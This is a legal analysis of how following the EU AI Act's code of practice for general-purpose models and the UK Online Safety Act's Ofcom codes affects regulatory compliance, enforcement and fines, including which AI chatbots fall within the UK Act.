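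Any expectation would also weaken if the Commission changed its assessment of a code. Article 56(6) requires it to keep evaluating the codes, and Article 56(9), which the amendment left unchanged, allows it to write common rules if a code proves inadequate. A company could then no longer rely on the old assessment for future conduct, although it would still have a fair argument about its past conduct. The EU courts do not appear to have ruled on any of these questions yet, which is unsurprising because the Commission's enforcement powers over these providers date only from August 2026.

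### One model defended in three ways

Suppose a systemic-risk model is very good at finding flaws in software, and a few months after its release, criminals use it to attack several hospital networks. The AI Office asks the developer to show that it properly assessed and mitigated this risk before release, as Article 55(1) requires. Assume that the developer ran the same tests and installed the same safeguards whichever route it used to show compliance.

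A harmonised standard, which does not yet exist, could specify the simulated attacks that a developer must run and the success rate above which it must restrict access. The developer would have to prove, largely by producing records, that it ran those simulations and that the model stayed below the limit. The Commission would then have to presume that the developer met the legal duty covered by the standard.

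To overcome the presumption, the Commission needs evidence that the assessment was inadequate despite meeting the standard. For example, it might find internal messages showing that the model did far better with tools that the standard did not require testers to use. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer wins. The presumption would not cover matters outside the standard, such as monitoring users after release. Drafters of standards try to keep these limits visible. Bisconti and Galisai note that drafters classify each clause as normative, which means a company has to follow it, or informative, which means it only explains.

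With no standard available, the developer can defend the model under the code. It presents its safety framework, the results of its tests during training, the outside evaluators' reports and the model report it gave the AI Office. The Commission has already accepted that this kind of process is a suitable way to meet Article 55, so the developer does not have to prove it. It must still defend its own decisions within the process, for example by explaining why its simulated attacks were state of the art and why it thought its safety margin was wide enough.

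The Commission must take all this into account, but it has no presumption to rebut. It could compare the developer's tests with those that other leading developers were running at the time and conclude that they fell short. If the evidence about the tests is evenly balanced, the developer has not demonstrated compliance. The developer is still in a fairly good position, because only a few of its decisions are in dispute.

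A developer that relies on its own method has the most to prove. It must first persuade the Commission that the method can satisfy Article 55, by explaining what it counts as a systemic cyber risk, why its tests measure that risk and how it set its risk threshold. It must then prove that it applied the method properly, as a signatory must for the code. Officials will compare the method with the code, although a difference between them is not by itself a breach. If the Commission doubts either the method or its application, the developer has not demonstrated compliance.

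The developer might succeed by any of the three routes, since its tests and safeguards are the same in each case. It could also combine them, for example by following the code on security and its own method on copyright.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, so failing to demonstrate compliance does not automatically lead to a fine. If the EU courts follow their approach in competition law, the Commission will have to prove the infringement whichever route the provider took to show compliance. When it sets the amount of a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code. The choice of route probably matters most earlier, when the provider is explaining how it complies and the Commission is deciding whether to demand more information or stronger safeguards.

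### Where standards for these models stand

Developers of general-purpose models still cannot gain a presumption of compliance by following a harmonised standard. As of May 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models, according to *Boiling the Frog*. Article 40 of the Act already provides for such requests. The July amendment told the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk AI systems and the product laws that overlap with the Act. It did not mention general-purpose models.

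Experience with high-risk systems suggests that a standard for models would take years even if the Commission requested one now. The duties for those systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July the legislature postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cited the late standards as one reason.

Frontier models are arguably harder to write a standard for, because a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be useless next year. The Commission might reasonably prefer to keep using a code, which it can update more quickly than a standard, though following a code has a weaker legal effect for developers.

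The one other way to obtain a presumption of conformity is for a model to meet common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission writes itself under Article 41. The Commission can write them only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or produced something unsatisfactory.

Signatories may rely on the code only "until a harmonised standard is published". If the first standard covered only model evaluation, then on a strict reading its publication would end reliance on the code for every duty in Article 55, including duties the standard did not cover, such as cybersecurity and incident reporting. It seems more sensible to apply the limit duty by duty, so that the code keeps its effect wherever there is no standard. The AI Office could avoid some of the difficulty by revising the code in time, since its role under Article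 56(8) includes encouraging the adaptation of codes "in light of emerging standards".

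## How does the UK rule on following Ofcom's codes work, and which AI services does it cover?

Under section 49 of the Online Safety Act, a company counts as complying with a duty once it takes every measure that Ofcom's codes recommend for that duty and that applies to its service. It does not have to sign anything or notify Ofcom. A provider that had these measures in place before Ofcom published the code gets the same protection as one that adopted them in response. An AI company can use this protection only if its product is an online service the Act covers.

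### How deemed compliance works

The main rule is in subsection (1) of section 49, *Relationship between duties and codes of practice*, and applies to each duty separately. A provider gets protection if it takes the measures recommended "for the purpose of compliance with the duty in question". A social network that took all the measures for its complaints procedure but only most of those for handling illegal content could therefore have protection only for its complaints procedure.

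Subsection (7) limits the measures to those "relevant to the provider and the service in question", so a small forum does not have to do everything a large video platform does. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* explains that the measures vary by type and size of service. Providers rate their own risk for each kind of harm as low, medium or high, and riskier services generally face more demanding measures. Some of the toughest, such as those on grooming, apply to high-risk services even when they are small. Ofcom also expects more from some large, low-risk services because they have more money and reach more people.

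A service that removes illegal posts will sometimes remove lawful ones by mistake, and scanning for illegal material can intrude on users' privacy. The Act therefore requires providers to have particular regard to free expression and privacy when they choose their safety measures. Under subsections (2) and (3), a provider also counts as complying with these duties if it takes the recommended measures that contain safeguards for free expression and privacy. Without these subsections, a company could follow a code on illegal content exactly, and Ofcom could still object that its measures gave too little weight to free speech.

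Subsection (4) applies the same rule to fraudulent advertising on the largest social networks and search engines. It has no practical effect yet, because Ofcom has published only drafts of the relevant codes.

### Duties that the codes cannot satisfy

The only other duties that qualify are those listed in subsection (9). They concern illegal content, children's safety, tools that let adults control what they see, content of democratic importance, journalism, content reporting and complaints.

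The most important omission is the duty to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. A provider cannot satisfy this duty by following a code, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya told clients when the children's codes came into force (*Online safety*, 2025). This matters because the provider's own risk ratings help determine which measures apply to it. A company that wrongly rates its grooming risk as low might take every measure for a low-risk service and still miss others it needed.

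The list also leaves out the duty to keep records and the duty on the largest platforms to notify recognised news publishers before removing their content. Those platforms must also assess and publish how their safety measures affect free expression and privacy, and they cannot satisfy that duty by following a code either. Ofcom writes guidance on several of these duties, but providers that follow it are not automatically deemed compliant.

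### Using alternative measures

A provider can meet a duty in its own way instead of following the code. Doing so does not in itself break the law, but the provider is no longer automatically treated as complying with that duty. Under subsection (5), a provider that takes this route must have particular regard to free expression and privacy.

Under section 23, or section 34 for search services, the provider must also keep a written record of which applicable measures it has not taken, what it does instead, how this meets the duty, and how the provider took account of free expression and privacy. For the main safety duties, it must also record whether its alternatives cover every area of the service for which the code recommends measures. A provider that follows the code only has to record which measures it has taken.

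When Ofcom assesses the alternatives, subsection (6) requires it to consider how far they extend across all relevant areas of the service, from its design to its staff policies. A company that hired more moderators instead of making a recommended design change would therefore need to explain why the design did not need to change. Ofcom must also consider, where appropriate, how far the alternatives include safeguards for free expression and privacy.

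The Act does not specify how an alternative should compare with the measure it replaces. The UK science and technology department's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* states that providers must be able to "demonstrate equivalent compliance with the duties". This suggests that an alternative must meet the legal duty as well as the recommended measure does, but need not serve the same purpose.

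When Ofcom consulted on the first codes, Google and the trade body techUK feared that it would penalise providers for using alternatives to the codes' measures. Meta wanted Ofcom to offer more than one way to earn the protection for a given measure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects that if a company falls short of the code and cannot justify its own approach, Ofcom will probably make it adopt the code's measures.

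Departing from the code is probably a bigger disadvantage for a company in the UK than in the EU. An EU signatory has to defend its choice of tests and safeguards anyway, so using its own method mainly adds the work of justifying that method. In the UK, a company that departs from the code loses a firm legal protection and has to defend choices it might otherwise never have had to discuss.

### How Ofcom makes a code

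Section 41 of the Act requires Ofcom to write codes on terrorism, child sexual exploitation and abuse, fraudulent advertising and the remaining duties. Ofcom combined the first illegal content codes into two documents, one for user-to-user services and one for search services, so that providers would not have to work out which code a measure came from.

Ofcom must consult a range of people and bodies on each draft code, including the Secretary of State, the Information Commissioner, representatives of providers, users, children and victims, and experts in human rights, public health and emerging technology. For codes on illegal content, it must also consult experts in criminal law enforcement and national security.

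Ofcom then sends the draft to the Secretary of State, who must put it before Parliament unless they intend to order changes. The Secretary of State can order changes to meet the UK's international obligations, or for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations. For the terrorism and child abuse codes, reasons of national security or public safety do not have to be exceptional. The Secretary of State cannot order Ofcom to include a particular measure in any code.

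Parliament cannot amend the draft. If either House rejects it within 40 days, not counting recesses of more than four days, Ofcom must prepare another. If neither House objects, Ofcom must issue the code, and it comes into force 21 days later. After some kinds of ministerial order, both Houses have to vote in favour instead. Ofcom can skip consultation and Parliament for minor amendments if the minister agrees.

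Ofcom's codes limit what the regulator can later demand from a company, so there is a stronger case for letting elected politicians block the codes than there was for the member states' vote that the EU dropped in July 2026.

However, the process is slow. Ofcom explained to a House of Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond to its decisions. Smith (2026), who writes a blog on internet law, quotes this evidence in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* and considers it a fair summary of the constraints. Smith argues that a law requiring Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years to put into practice.

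### The codes in force and the changes made in 2026

The first illegal content codes came into force in March 2025, and the children's codes followed on 25 July 2025. Ofcom started with measures it already had enough evidence for and planned to add more later. It consulted on a large package of additions in June 2025.

Ofcom moved one of those additions ahead of the rest after the Prime Minister promised quick action on intimate images shared without consent. Its decision, published on 18 May 2026, recommends that certain services use hash-matching, which compares each image with digital fingerprints of known abusive images, to stop people from uploading them again. In a notice of 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the measure in place, so it has probably applied since the autumn.

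The rest of the package reached Parliament on 16 November 2026, 17 months after the consultation began. It amends four codes and adds a new one on proactive technology, tools that look for illegal content without waiting for a user to report it. According to the minister's statement, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), Ofcom recommends that relevant services detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse, use hash-matching against known terrorist material, and ban users who generate or share child sexual abuse content. Because of the Christmas recess, these measures will probably not take effect before late January or February 2027. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against more kinds of harm.

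Ofcom is also preparing codes for the largest services. On 10 July 2026 it published drafts covering fraudulent advertising and the additional duties of eleven designated platforms, such as providing tools for adult users and protecting journalism. The consultation on the additional duties closed on 2 October, and final decisions should come by mid-2027, according to a legal analysis on LexBlog. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), gives mid-2027 as the date for putting the whole Act into effect.

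### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act has no separate category for AI. It covers a chatbot that is, or is part of, a user-to-user service, a search service or a service that publishes pornography, as the Act defines them. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explained how these definitions apply, after users of one platform had made chatbots imitating real people and dead children.

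| AI product | Position under the Act in December 2026 | Can following a code bring deemed compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated post on a social network | Same rules as a post written by a person | Yes |
| Chatbot with group chat, or a way to share its output with other users | User-to-user service | Yes |
| Library of chatbots that users make for one another | User-to-user service | Yes |
| Chatbot that searches the live web | Search service | Yes |
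| Tool that can generate pornographic images, video or audio | Must use age checks | Not for the age-check duty |
| Private chatbot with none of these features | Outside the Act | No |
| Model supplied to other companies | Outside the Act | No |

Section 49 of the Act protects only user-to-user and search services under Part 3, while the duties of services that publish pornography are in Part 5. An image generator that the Act covers only because it can make pornography therefore has no code to follow, although Ofcom has written guidance on age checks.

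Even if the Act covers a service, the safety duties may not apply to everything its chatbot produces. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* that a user-to-user provider has to act only on user-generated content, and that the output of an account the provider controls is not user-generated. A social network's own assistant might therefore give a user harmful advice in a private conversation without triggering those duties. If the user then posts the same advice, Ofcom treats it as user-generated content and the duties apply. The position is less clear when the assistant writes in a group chat, because Ofcom's letter establishes that such a service falls within the Act, but not whether every message from the provider's own chatbot counts as user content.

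According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts with only one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Two companies' chatbots could therefore run on the same model and give the same dangerous answer, but only the company whose chatbot has a sharing button would have duties under the Act. Which rules apply depends on how a company packages its model, even where the packaging makes little difference to the risk.

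The Act also does not regulate the training or release of models. It does not require a developer that trains a frontier model in the UK, or publishes its weights there, to test whether the model could help with biological weapons or to protect it from theft. The UK therefore has no equivalent of the EU code for frontier models. A company that offers a search-enabled chatbot in both the EU and the UK might use the EU code to show that it manages the model's risks, and use Ofcom's search codes to meet its duties to UK users.

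### What changed for chatbots in 2026

The gap became a political problem when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where Grok was available, but could not open an equivalent one into Grok as a separate service because of the Act's scope.

Parliament responded by adding section 216A to the Online Safety Act through the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April. The section lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) says the power applies to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content. While the proposal was still before Parliament, Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act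 to tackle AI harms* reported that it would let ministers amend any provision of the Act for this purpose, and quoted a critic who objected to using such wide powers.

The same law created offences aimed at tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these offences apply to both individuals and companies (Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026)). But section 216A does not bring any chatbot into the Online Safety Act until ministers make regulations.

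The government opened a consultation on those regulations on 8 December 2026. It is asking which services the rules should cover and what their providers should have to do. The consultation extends to image, video and audio generators and to AI agents that act for a user. Providers brought fully into scope would have to assess how likely their service is to *produce* illegal content, and then reduce that likelihood. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from DCMS, the department now responsible for online safety.

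The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers a separate power to require services to keep out children below a certain age or restrict particular features. In July the government said it would require regular breaks for under-18s who use chatbots and might ban chatbots that pose a serious threat to children. These rules also need regulations to take effect.

It is not yet clear how Ofcom's codes would fit the new duties. The current measures mostly deal with what users post and what search engines find, not what a model generates. If ministers simply extended section 49 to chatbots, a company might count as complying even if the measures it took did little about its model's answers. The regulations could avoid this by delaying the duties until Ofcom has written suitable measures, though the November package suggests writing them might take well over a year.

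### A chatbot company chooses a measure

Suppose an app lets users design AI characters, generate pictures of them and post the pictures in a public gallery. The app is a user-to-user service because other users can see the gallery. Suppose also that the company's risk assessment finds a high risk that people will post sexual images of others without their consent, and that Ofcom's hash-matching measure applies to the app.

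The company's engineers are not impressed with the measure because hash-matching finds copies of images already in a database, whereas most abusive pictures on this app would be new fakes. They would prefer a filter that stops the app from generating sexual images of real people and checks every picture again before it reaches the gallery.

If the company uses the filter *instead* of hash-matching, it loses deemed compliance with the illegal content duties for which Ofcom recommends that measure. It keeps deemed compliance with other duties, such as those on complaints, if it has taken all the measures recommended for them. It must record why the filter meets the illegal content duties. Ofcom would probably ask how often the filter fails and whether people can upload pictures from elsewhere. If they can, a victim whose photograph is already in a database might have less protection than under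 the code. If the gallery accepts only pictures made in the app, the company has a much better case.

The company would also have to show that it had considered free expression and privacy, for example by letting users appeal when the filter blocks a lawful picture. Hash-matching has similar problems. Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation worried that databases with unverified entries would flag innocent images, and Ofcom has drafted guidance on how many matches humans should review. But a company that takes the recommended measures with their safeguards counts as complying with the free expression and privacy duties.

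The company would probably do best to use both tools, if it can afford them. It would still be deemed compliant because it takes the recommended measure along with the others that apply, and the filter would deal with the new fakes. Read literally, subsection (2) would even treat the company as having given enough weight to free expression when it designed the filter. Ofcom might reply that the protection covers only the measures in the code, and section 49 does not clearly settle the point.

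The company could also close the gallery and let users generate pictures only for themselves. If the app had no other way to share content and no web search, it would stop being a user-to-user or search service, and Ofcom's codes would no longer apply. The app would still need age checks if it could generate pornographic images. Otherwise it would be outside the Act, at least until ministers use their new power.

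## What can the regulator still challenge when a company follows the code?

A regulator that is unhappy with a company following an endorsed code could make any of four arguments:

- The company left out something the code asks for.
- It did what the code asks, but did it badly.
- It followed the code well, but the law requires more.
- The code itself is inadequate.

The European Commission can make all four challenges, although the last is a criticism of the code rather than the company. Ofcom can pursue a company for leaving out measures and usually for carrying them out badly. If Ofcom thinks the law requires more than its codes recommend, it generally has to change the codes first.

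### Missing measures

If a signatory to the EU code releases a systemic-risk model without outside testing and never looked for an outside evaluator, it breaks the code unless the model qualifies for an exception. The AI Office can ask the company about this directly, because Article 89 of the AI Act lets the Office monitor whether providers adhere to codes.

Breaking the code is not in itself an infringement of the Act, so the Commission has to show that the missing test breached a legal duty. It would probably rely on the Article 55 duty to evaluate models using methods that reflect the state of the art. The developer can reply that it met this duty in another way, but it then has to justify its alternative, as a company that never signed the code would. A justification given after the event is also likely to look like an excuse.

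Similarly, in the UK, the provider loses deemed compliance for the duty concerned, and Ofcom must then decide whether the provider breached that duty. Under section 50 of the Online Safety Act (*Codes of practice about duties*), Ofcom must take into account relevant parts of the code that were in force at the time, so a measure added in 2027 should carry little weight in a dispute about 2026. A provider that skipped a measure without recording what it did instead also breaches a separate legal duty to keep that record.

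### Measures carried out badly

Suppose a developer hired outside evaluators but gave them three days and a version of the model that refused most dangerous questions. The company could truthfully tell the AI Office that outsiders had tested its model, but the tests would reveal very little about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

The Commission can fairly easily challenge a company that tests its model for only three days, using a version that refuses testers' questions, because the EU code sets standards of quality as well as listing steps. Three days is far less than the code suggests for most evaluations, and testers cannot bring out a model's full abilities if it refuses to answer them. Such testing breaches the code, and probably Article 55 of the AI Act too.

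Less obvious cases will be harder to prove. Officials may have to show that better tests were available when the developer chose its own, and they need to understand the tests well enough to argue with the people who designed them. The EU legislature seems to have been aware of this, since it asked the Commission in recital 29 of the July 2026 amendments (published on EUR-Lex) to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise".

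In the UK, what Ofcom can still challenge depends on how it has worded the measure. A provider is deemed compliant if it "takes or uses the measures described" in a code. If the description includes a standard, such as keeping a database of known abusive images up to date, a provider with an outdated database has not taken the measure, and Ofcom can treat it like a provider with no database.

Some measures set much less of a standard. If a code recommends only that a company make a named senior person accountable for safety, Ofcom can check that this person exists and really has the responsibility, but it would struggle to argue that the company loses its protection because that person makes poor decisions.

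### When the law may require more than the code

Much of the EU code is worded so generally that the Commission can present most complaints about testing or safeguards as failures to follow the code. It will seldom need to argue that the law requires more than the code, and that argument matters mainly where the code is specific.

Security is a good example, because the code's minimum list of attackers leaves out hostile governments. Suppose a developer can keep out everyone on the list and has no particular reason to expect an attack by a foreign government, but one steals its model's weights. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and the Commission might argue that adequate protection for such a powerful model has to withstand governments too.

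The Commission has no presumption of compliance to overcome, but it would be challenging a security target that it accepted as adequate in August 2025. It can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and negligence would be hard to prove. It would more likely press for stronger security from then on than seek a fine for past conduct.

Ofcom mostly cannot make the equivalent argument. A provider that takes every relevant measure for a duty covered by section 49 counts as complying with that duty, even if Ofcom now has good evidence that the measures do not work. Ofcom has to amend the code and wait for the amendment to take effect. The latest package took 17 months to reach Parliament, and during that time a company could still count as complying with its safety duties without adopting any of the new measures.

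Ofcom can still find that a company assessed its risks badly, because deemed compliance does not cover the risk assessment. If its investigation also uncovers a risk of serious harm that the company is not managing effectively, Ofcom can decide that the safety duties apply as if the company's own assessment had identified that risk. A company that underestimated a risk, and so took only the measures for a low-risk service, may therefore have to do more.

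Ofcom can also issue a notice ordering a provider to use accredited technology to find terrorist or child sexual abuse content, or to try to develop its own. Ofcom does not have to prove a breach first, but it must get a report from an independent expert and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. Section 50 requires Ofcom to take its codes into account here too, so a provider that follows them has a reasonable argument that a notice is unnecessary.

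### When the code itself is inadequate

If the Commission finds the EU code inadequate and replaces it with common rules, the Act gives signatories no transition period. In theory, they could immediately lose their main way of showing compliance, though the Commission would have strong reason to give them time to adapt.

While the 2025 finding of adequacy stands, the Commission would struggle to argue in a case against one company that the code is too weak, because the Commission's own published opinion would be the company's best evidence. The Commission would be wiser to revise the opinion first.

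Ofcom wrote the UK codes, so it is largely responsible if one is inadequate. It must keep every code under review. The Secretary of State can also require a review of the terrorism and child abuse codes for reasons of national security or public safety. If Ofcom then concludes that a code needs no changes, the Secretary of State has 45 days to order them anyway.

Ofcom can also withdraw a code, and the Act requires it only to publish a notice, with no consultation or vote. This would presumably end deemed compliance under that code from then on. Ofcom is unlikely to do this, because it has a duty to issue these codes, and a court might well object if it withdrew one without replacing it.

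| Regulator's argument | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| The company left out a measure | Yes, if the omission also breaches the Act | Yes, if the company did not meet the duty in another way |
| The company carried out a measure badly | Yes | Yes, if the measure as written includes the standard that the company missed |
| The law requires more than the code | Yes, but difficult where the code is specific | Mostly no, until Ofcom amends the code |
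| The code is inadequate | Yes, by changing its assessment or writing common rules for the future | Yes, by amending, replacing or withdrawing the code |

### How the Commission investigates

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasoning. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a company for something it did between August 2025 and August 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. This will not matter much if the breach continued after August 2026.

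The AI Office usually begins with informal talks. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice for assessing compliance and says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. The Office had already been holding such talks for a year, mostly with companies that were implementing the code.

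If the talks fail, the Commission can demand information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Officials could use this power to obtain more than a signatory has already sent them. For example, the model report may contain only a few samples from each evaluation, but the Commission could ask for the complete results.

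Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can also test a model after consulting the AI Board. To check whether a provider is complying, it must first have asked for information and found the answers insufficient. It can investigate systemic risks from one of the most advanced models without taking that step or suspecting a breach. A developer that has followed the code fully may therefore still have to give officials access to its model.

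The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far that access can go. Besides access through a programming interface, the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and alter the system's internal state while the model is running. The access can equal or exceed what the provider gives its own employees, but it must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The provider must also remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the tests.

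The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do. This is sensible, because a company that could see the test questions might train its model to do well on them, or at least prepare its defence before officials had finished testing.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must also declare their interests and keep the provider's information secure. The independence check could rule out quite a few good candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models have recently done paid work for the companies that build them. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment in response only if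 the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by Lawfare, ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. That seems fair for the access rules, but Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly allow officials to search a model developer's offices. The July 2026 amendments do provide for on-site inspections of AI *systems* that the Office supervises, including many products that companies build on their own models. The code covers only the model, so it offers a developer little help if the Office investigates its chatbot under those rules.

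### Who can prompt an investigation

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office on risks from general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) says that at least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree to an alert. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

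The panel can raise a concern without alleging that the company broke the law or the code. For example, its members might notice that a model becomes much more dangerous when people connect it to a new kind of tool. If the panel gives good reasons, it can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider has infringed the Act. They must state the facts, the provisions concerned and their reasons. They may be the first to notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation, although some will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before deciding to close the proceedings without a fine.

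Members of the public have no matching right to complain to the AI Office about a model. They can complain to a national authority, which may ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority needs this for its own work, as the amended text from Osborne Clarke shows.

### Corrective measures and urgent bans

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. The Commission can also ask for safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that ignores these requests.

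The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. The Commission can therefore ask a developer to fix an inadequate copyright policy straight away, but if the developer's risk assessment is inadequate, it apparently has to evaluate the model before it can ask for better safeguards. Oddly, the power to withdraw a model does not require an evaluation first, only that the request be necessary and appropriate, as the general rule requires. A court would probably expect very good evidence that a withdrawal met that test.

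The Commission can ask for safeguards without proving a breach, which makes this power particularly important for companies that follow the code. In the example of the stolen weights, the Commission could evaluate the model, conclude that a second theft would create a serious risk, and ask for stronger security. Even if the developer had complied with the law all along, it would have to act or risk a fine.

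A developer can also offer to introduce safeguards while discussing the problem with the AI Office. The Commission can make this offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This way, the developer avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets a specific, enforceable promise, which the code's general wording often does not provide.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement (evidence that points to a breach on first examination) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

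In practice, the regulator might learn of the danger too late. It may not receive the model report in time, and would then have to rely on the safety framework, its earlier talks with the company or a warning from someone else.

The power to order interim measures may also be open to legal challenge. It appears in Article 5 of the implementing regulation but not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the AI Act. An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not add essential elements to it. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it restrict a model and that Article 5 only sets out how to do so in an emergency. A challenge would still be credible, because the legislature put the equivalent power in the text of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

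### Fines and the right to reply

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

Following the code should help a company show that it was not negligent. It helps much less if the AI Office had told the company that its tests were weak and the company kept using them. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure, and following the code is no real defence to any of these.

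When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must take into account commitments that the provider made in a code. The Act does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a signatory that made a serious effort should pay less than a company that did nothing. But the Act refers to commitments that were made, whether or not the company kept them, and the Commission could reasonably impose a higher fine because a company never tried to keep its promise.

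A company that follows the code without signing it has made no commitment in the code, so it could not rely on this provision. It could still argue that its efforts make a large fine disproportionate. A company that signed only one chapter would presumably get credit only when fined for a breach on that chapter's subject.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be no more than 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence. The provider can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Three weeks is a short time to defend several months of technical decisions, so a signatory that has kept its framework, test results and model report in good order will find it much easier to reply.

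The provider can see the documents the Commission cites, with confidential parts removed. In most cases, only the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they are not allowed to share it with the provider.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a closed case on grounds that include broken commitments, ineffective measures, misleading information and a significant change in the model's systemic risks. A developer that settled a case honestly and kept its commitments might therefore face the same case again because its model had become more dangerous than expected.

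The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel it, reduce it or increase it.

### How Ofcom checks and punishes

Because the UK rule protects companies that actually take the measures, many disputes there will be about whether a company has taken them. The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom strong powers to find out. Ofcom can require a provider to hand over existing information or produce new information. It can also require the provider to run a test and let officials watch remotely, in real time, how a system or algorithm works. For example, if a company claims to use hash-matching, Ofcom could ask it to run test images through the tool, then check how many the tool catches.

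Ofcom can also commission a report from an outside expert at the provider's expense, interview staff, inspect premises and carry out audits. Failing to answer a formal request for information is a breach, however good the provider's safety measures are. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan for this in 2025. Failing to answer can also be a crime, and a senior manager named in the response may be personally liable.

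If Ofcom believes that a provider has broken a duty, it sends a provisional notice and considers the provider's reply. It can then issue a final decision ordering the provider to take particular steps, pay a penalty, or both. The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Qualifying revenue is broadly what the provider earns from services that the Act regulates. The percentage is more than three times the EU figure, but the maximum fine may not be larger for a company that earns most of its money from other sources.

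Ofcom does not have to prove intent or negligence, so a company that loses deemed compliance can face a penalty for an honest mistake. This makes deemed compliance more valuable. The UK Act also has no rule that gives a company credit for promising to follow a code, although Ofcom must consider any steps the company took towards complying when it sets the penalty. A provider that took nine of ten relevant measures for a duty would lose deemed compliance for that duty, but could reasonably expect a smaller penalty than one that took none.

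In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop working with a service, or to make internet providers block access to it in the UK.

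## How have regulators treated code followers so far?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models for only four months, so nobody yet knows how much the EU code protects a company in a dispute. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent formal questions to dozens of developers, apparently including signatories, and was still deciding whether to open its first proceedings. Ofcom started earlier and has fined several companies, but none of its published decisions seems to depend on whether a company followed a code.

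### The first formal requests in the EU

Before August 2026 the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation and did not always get it. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official had found larger providers hesitant to share information, even the training-data summary that the Act requires. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. According to the European Commission, most of the companies with the most advanced models have signed the code, so some of the hesitant providers had probably signed it.

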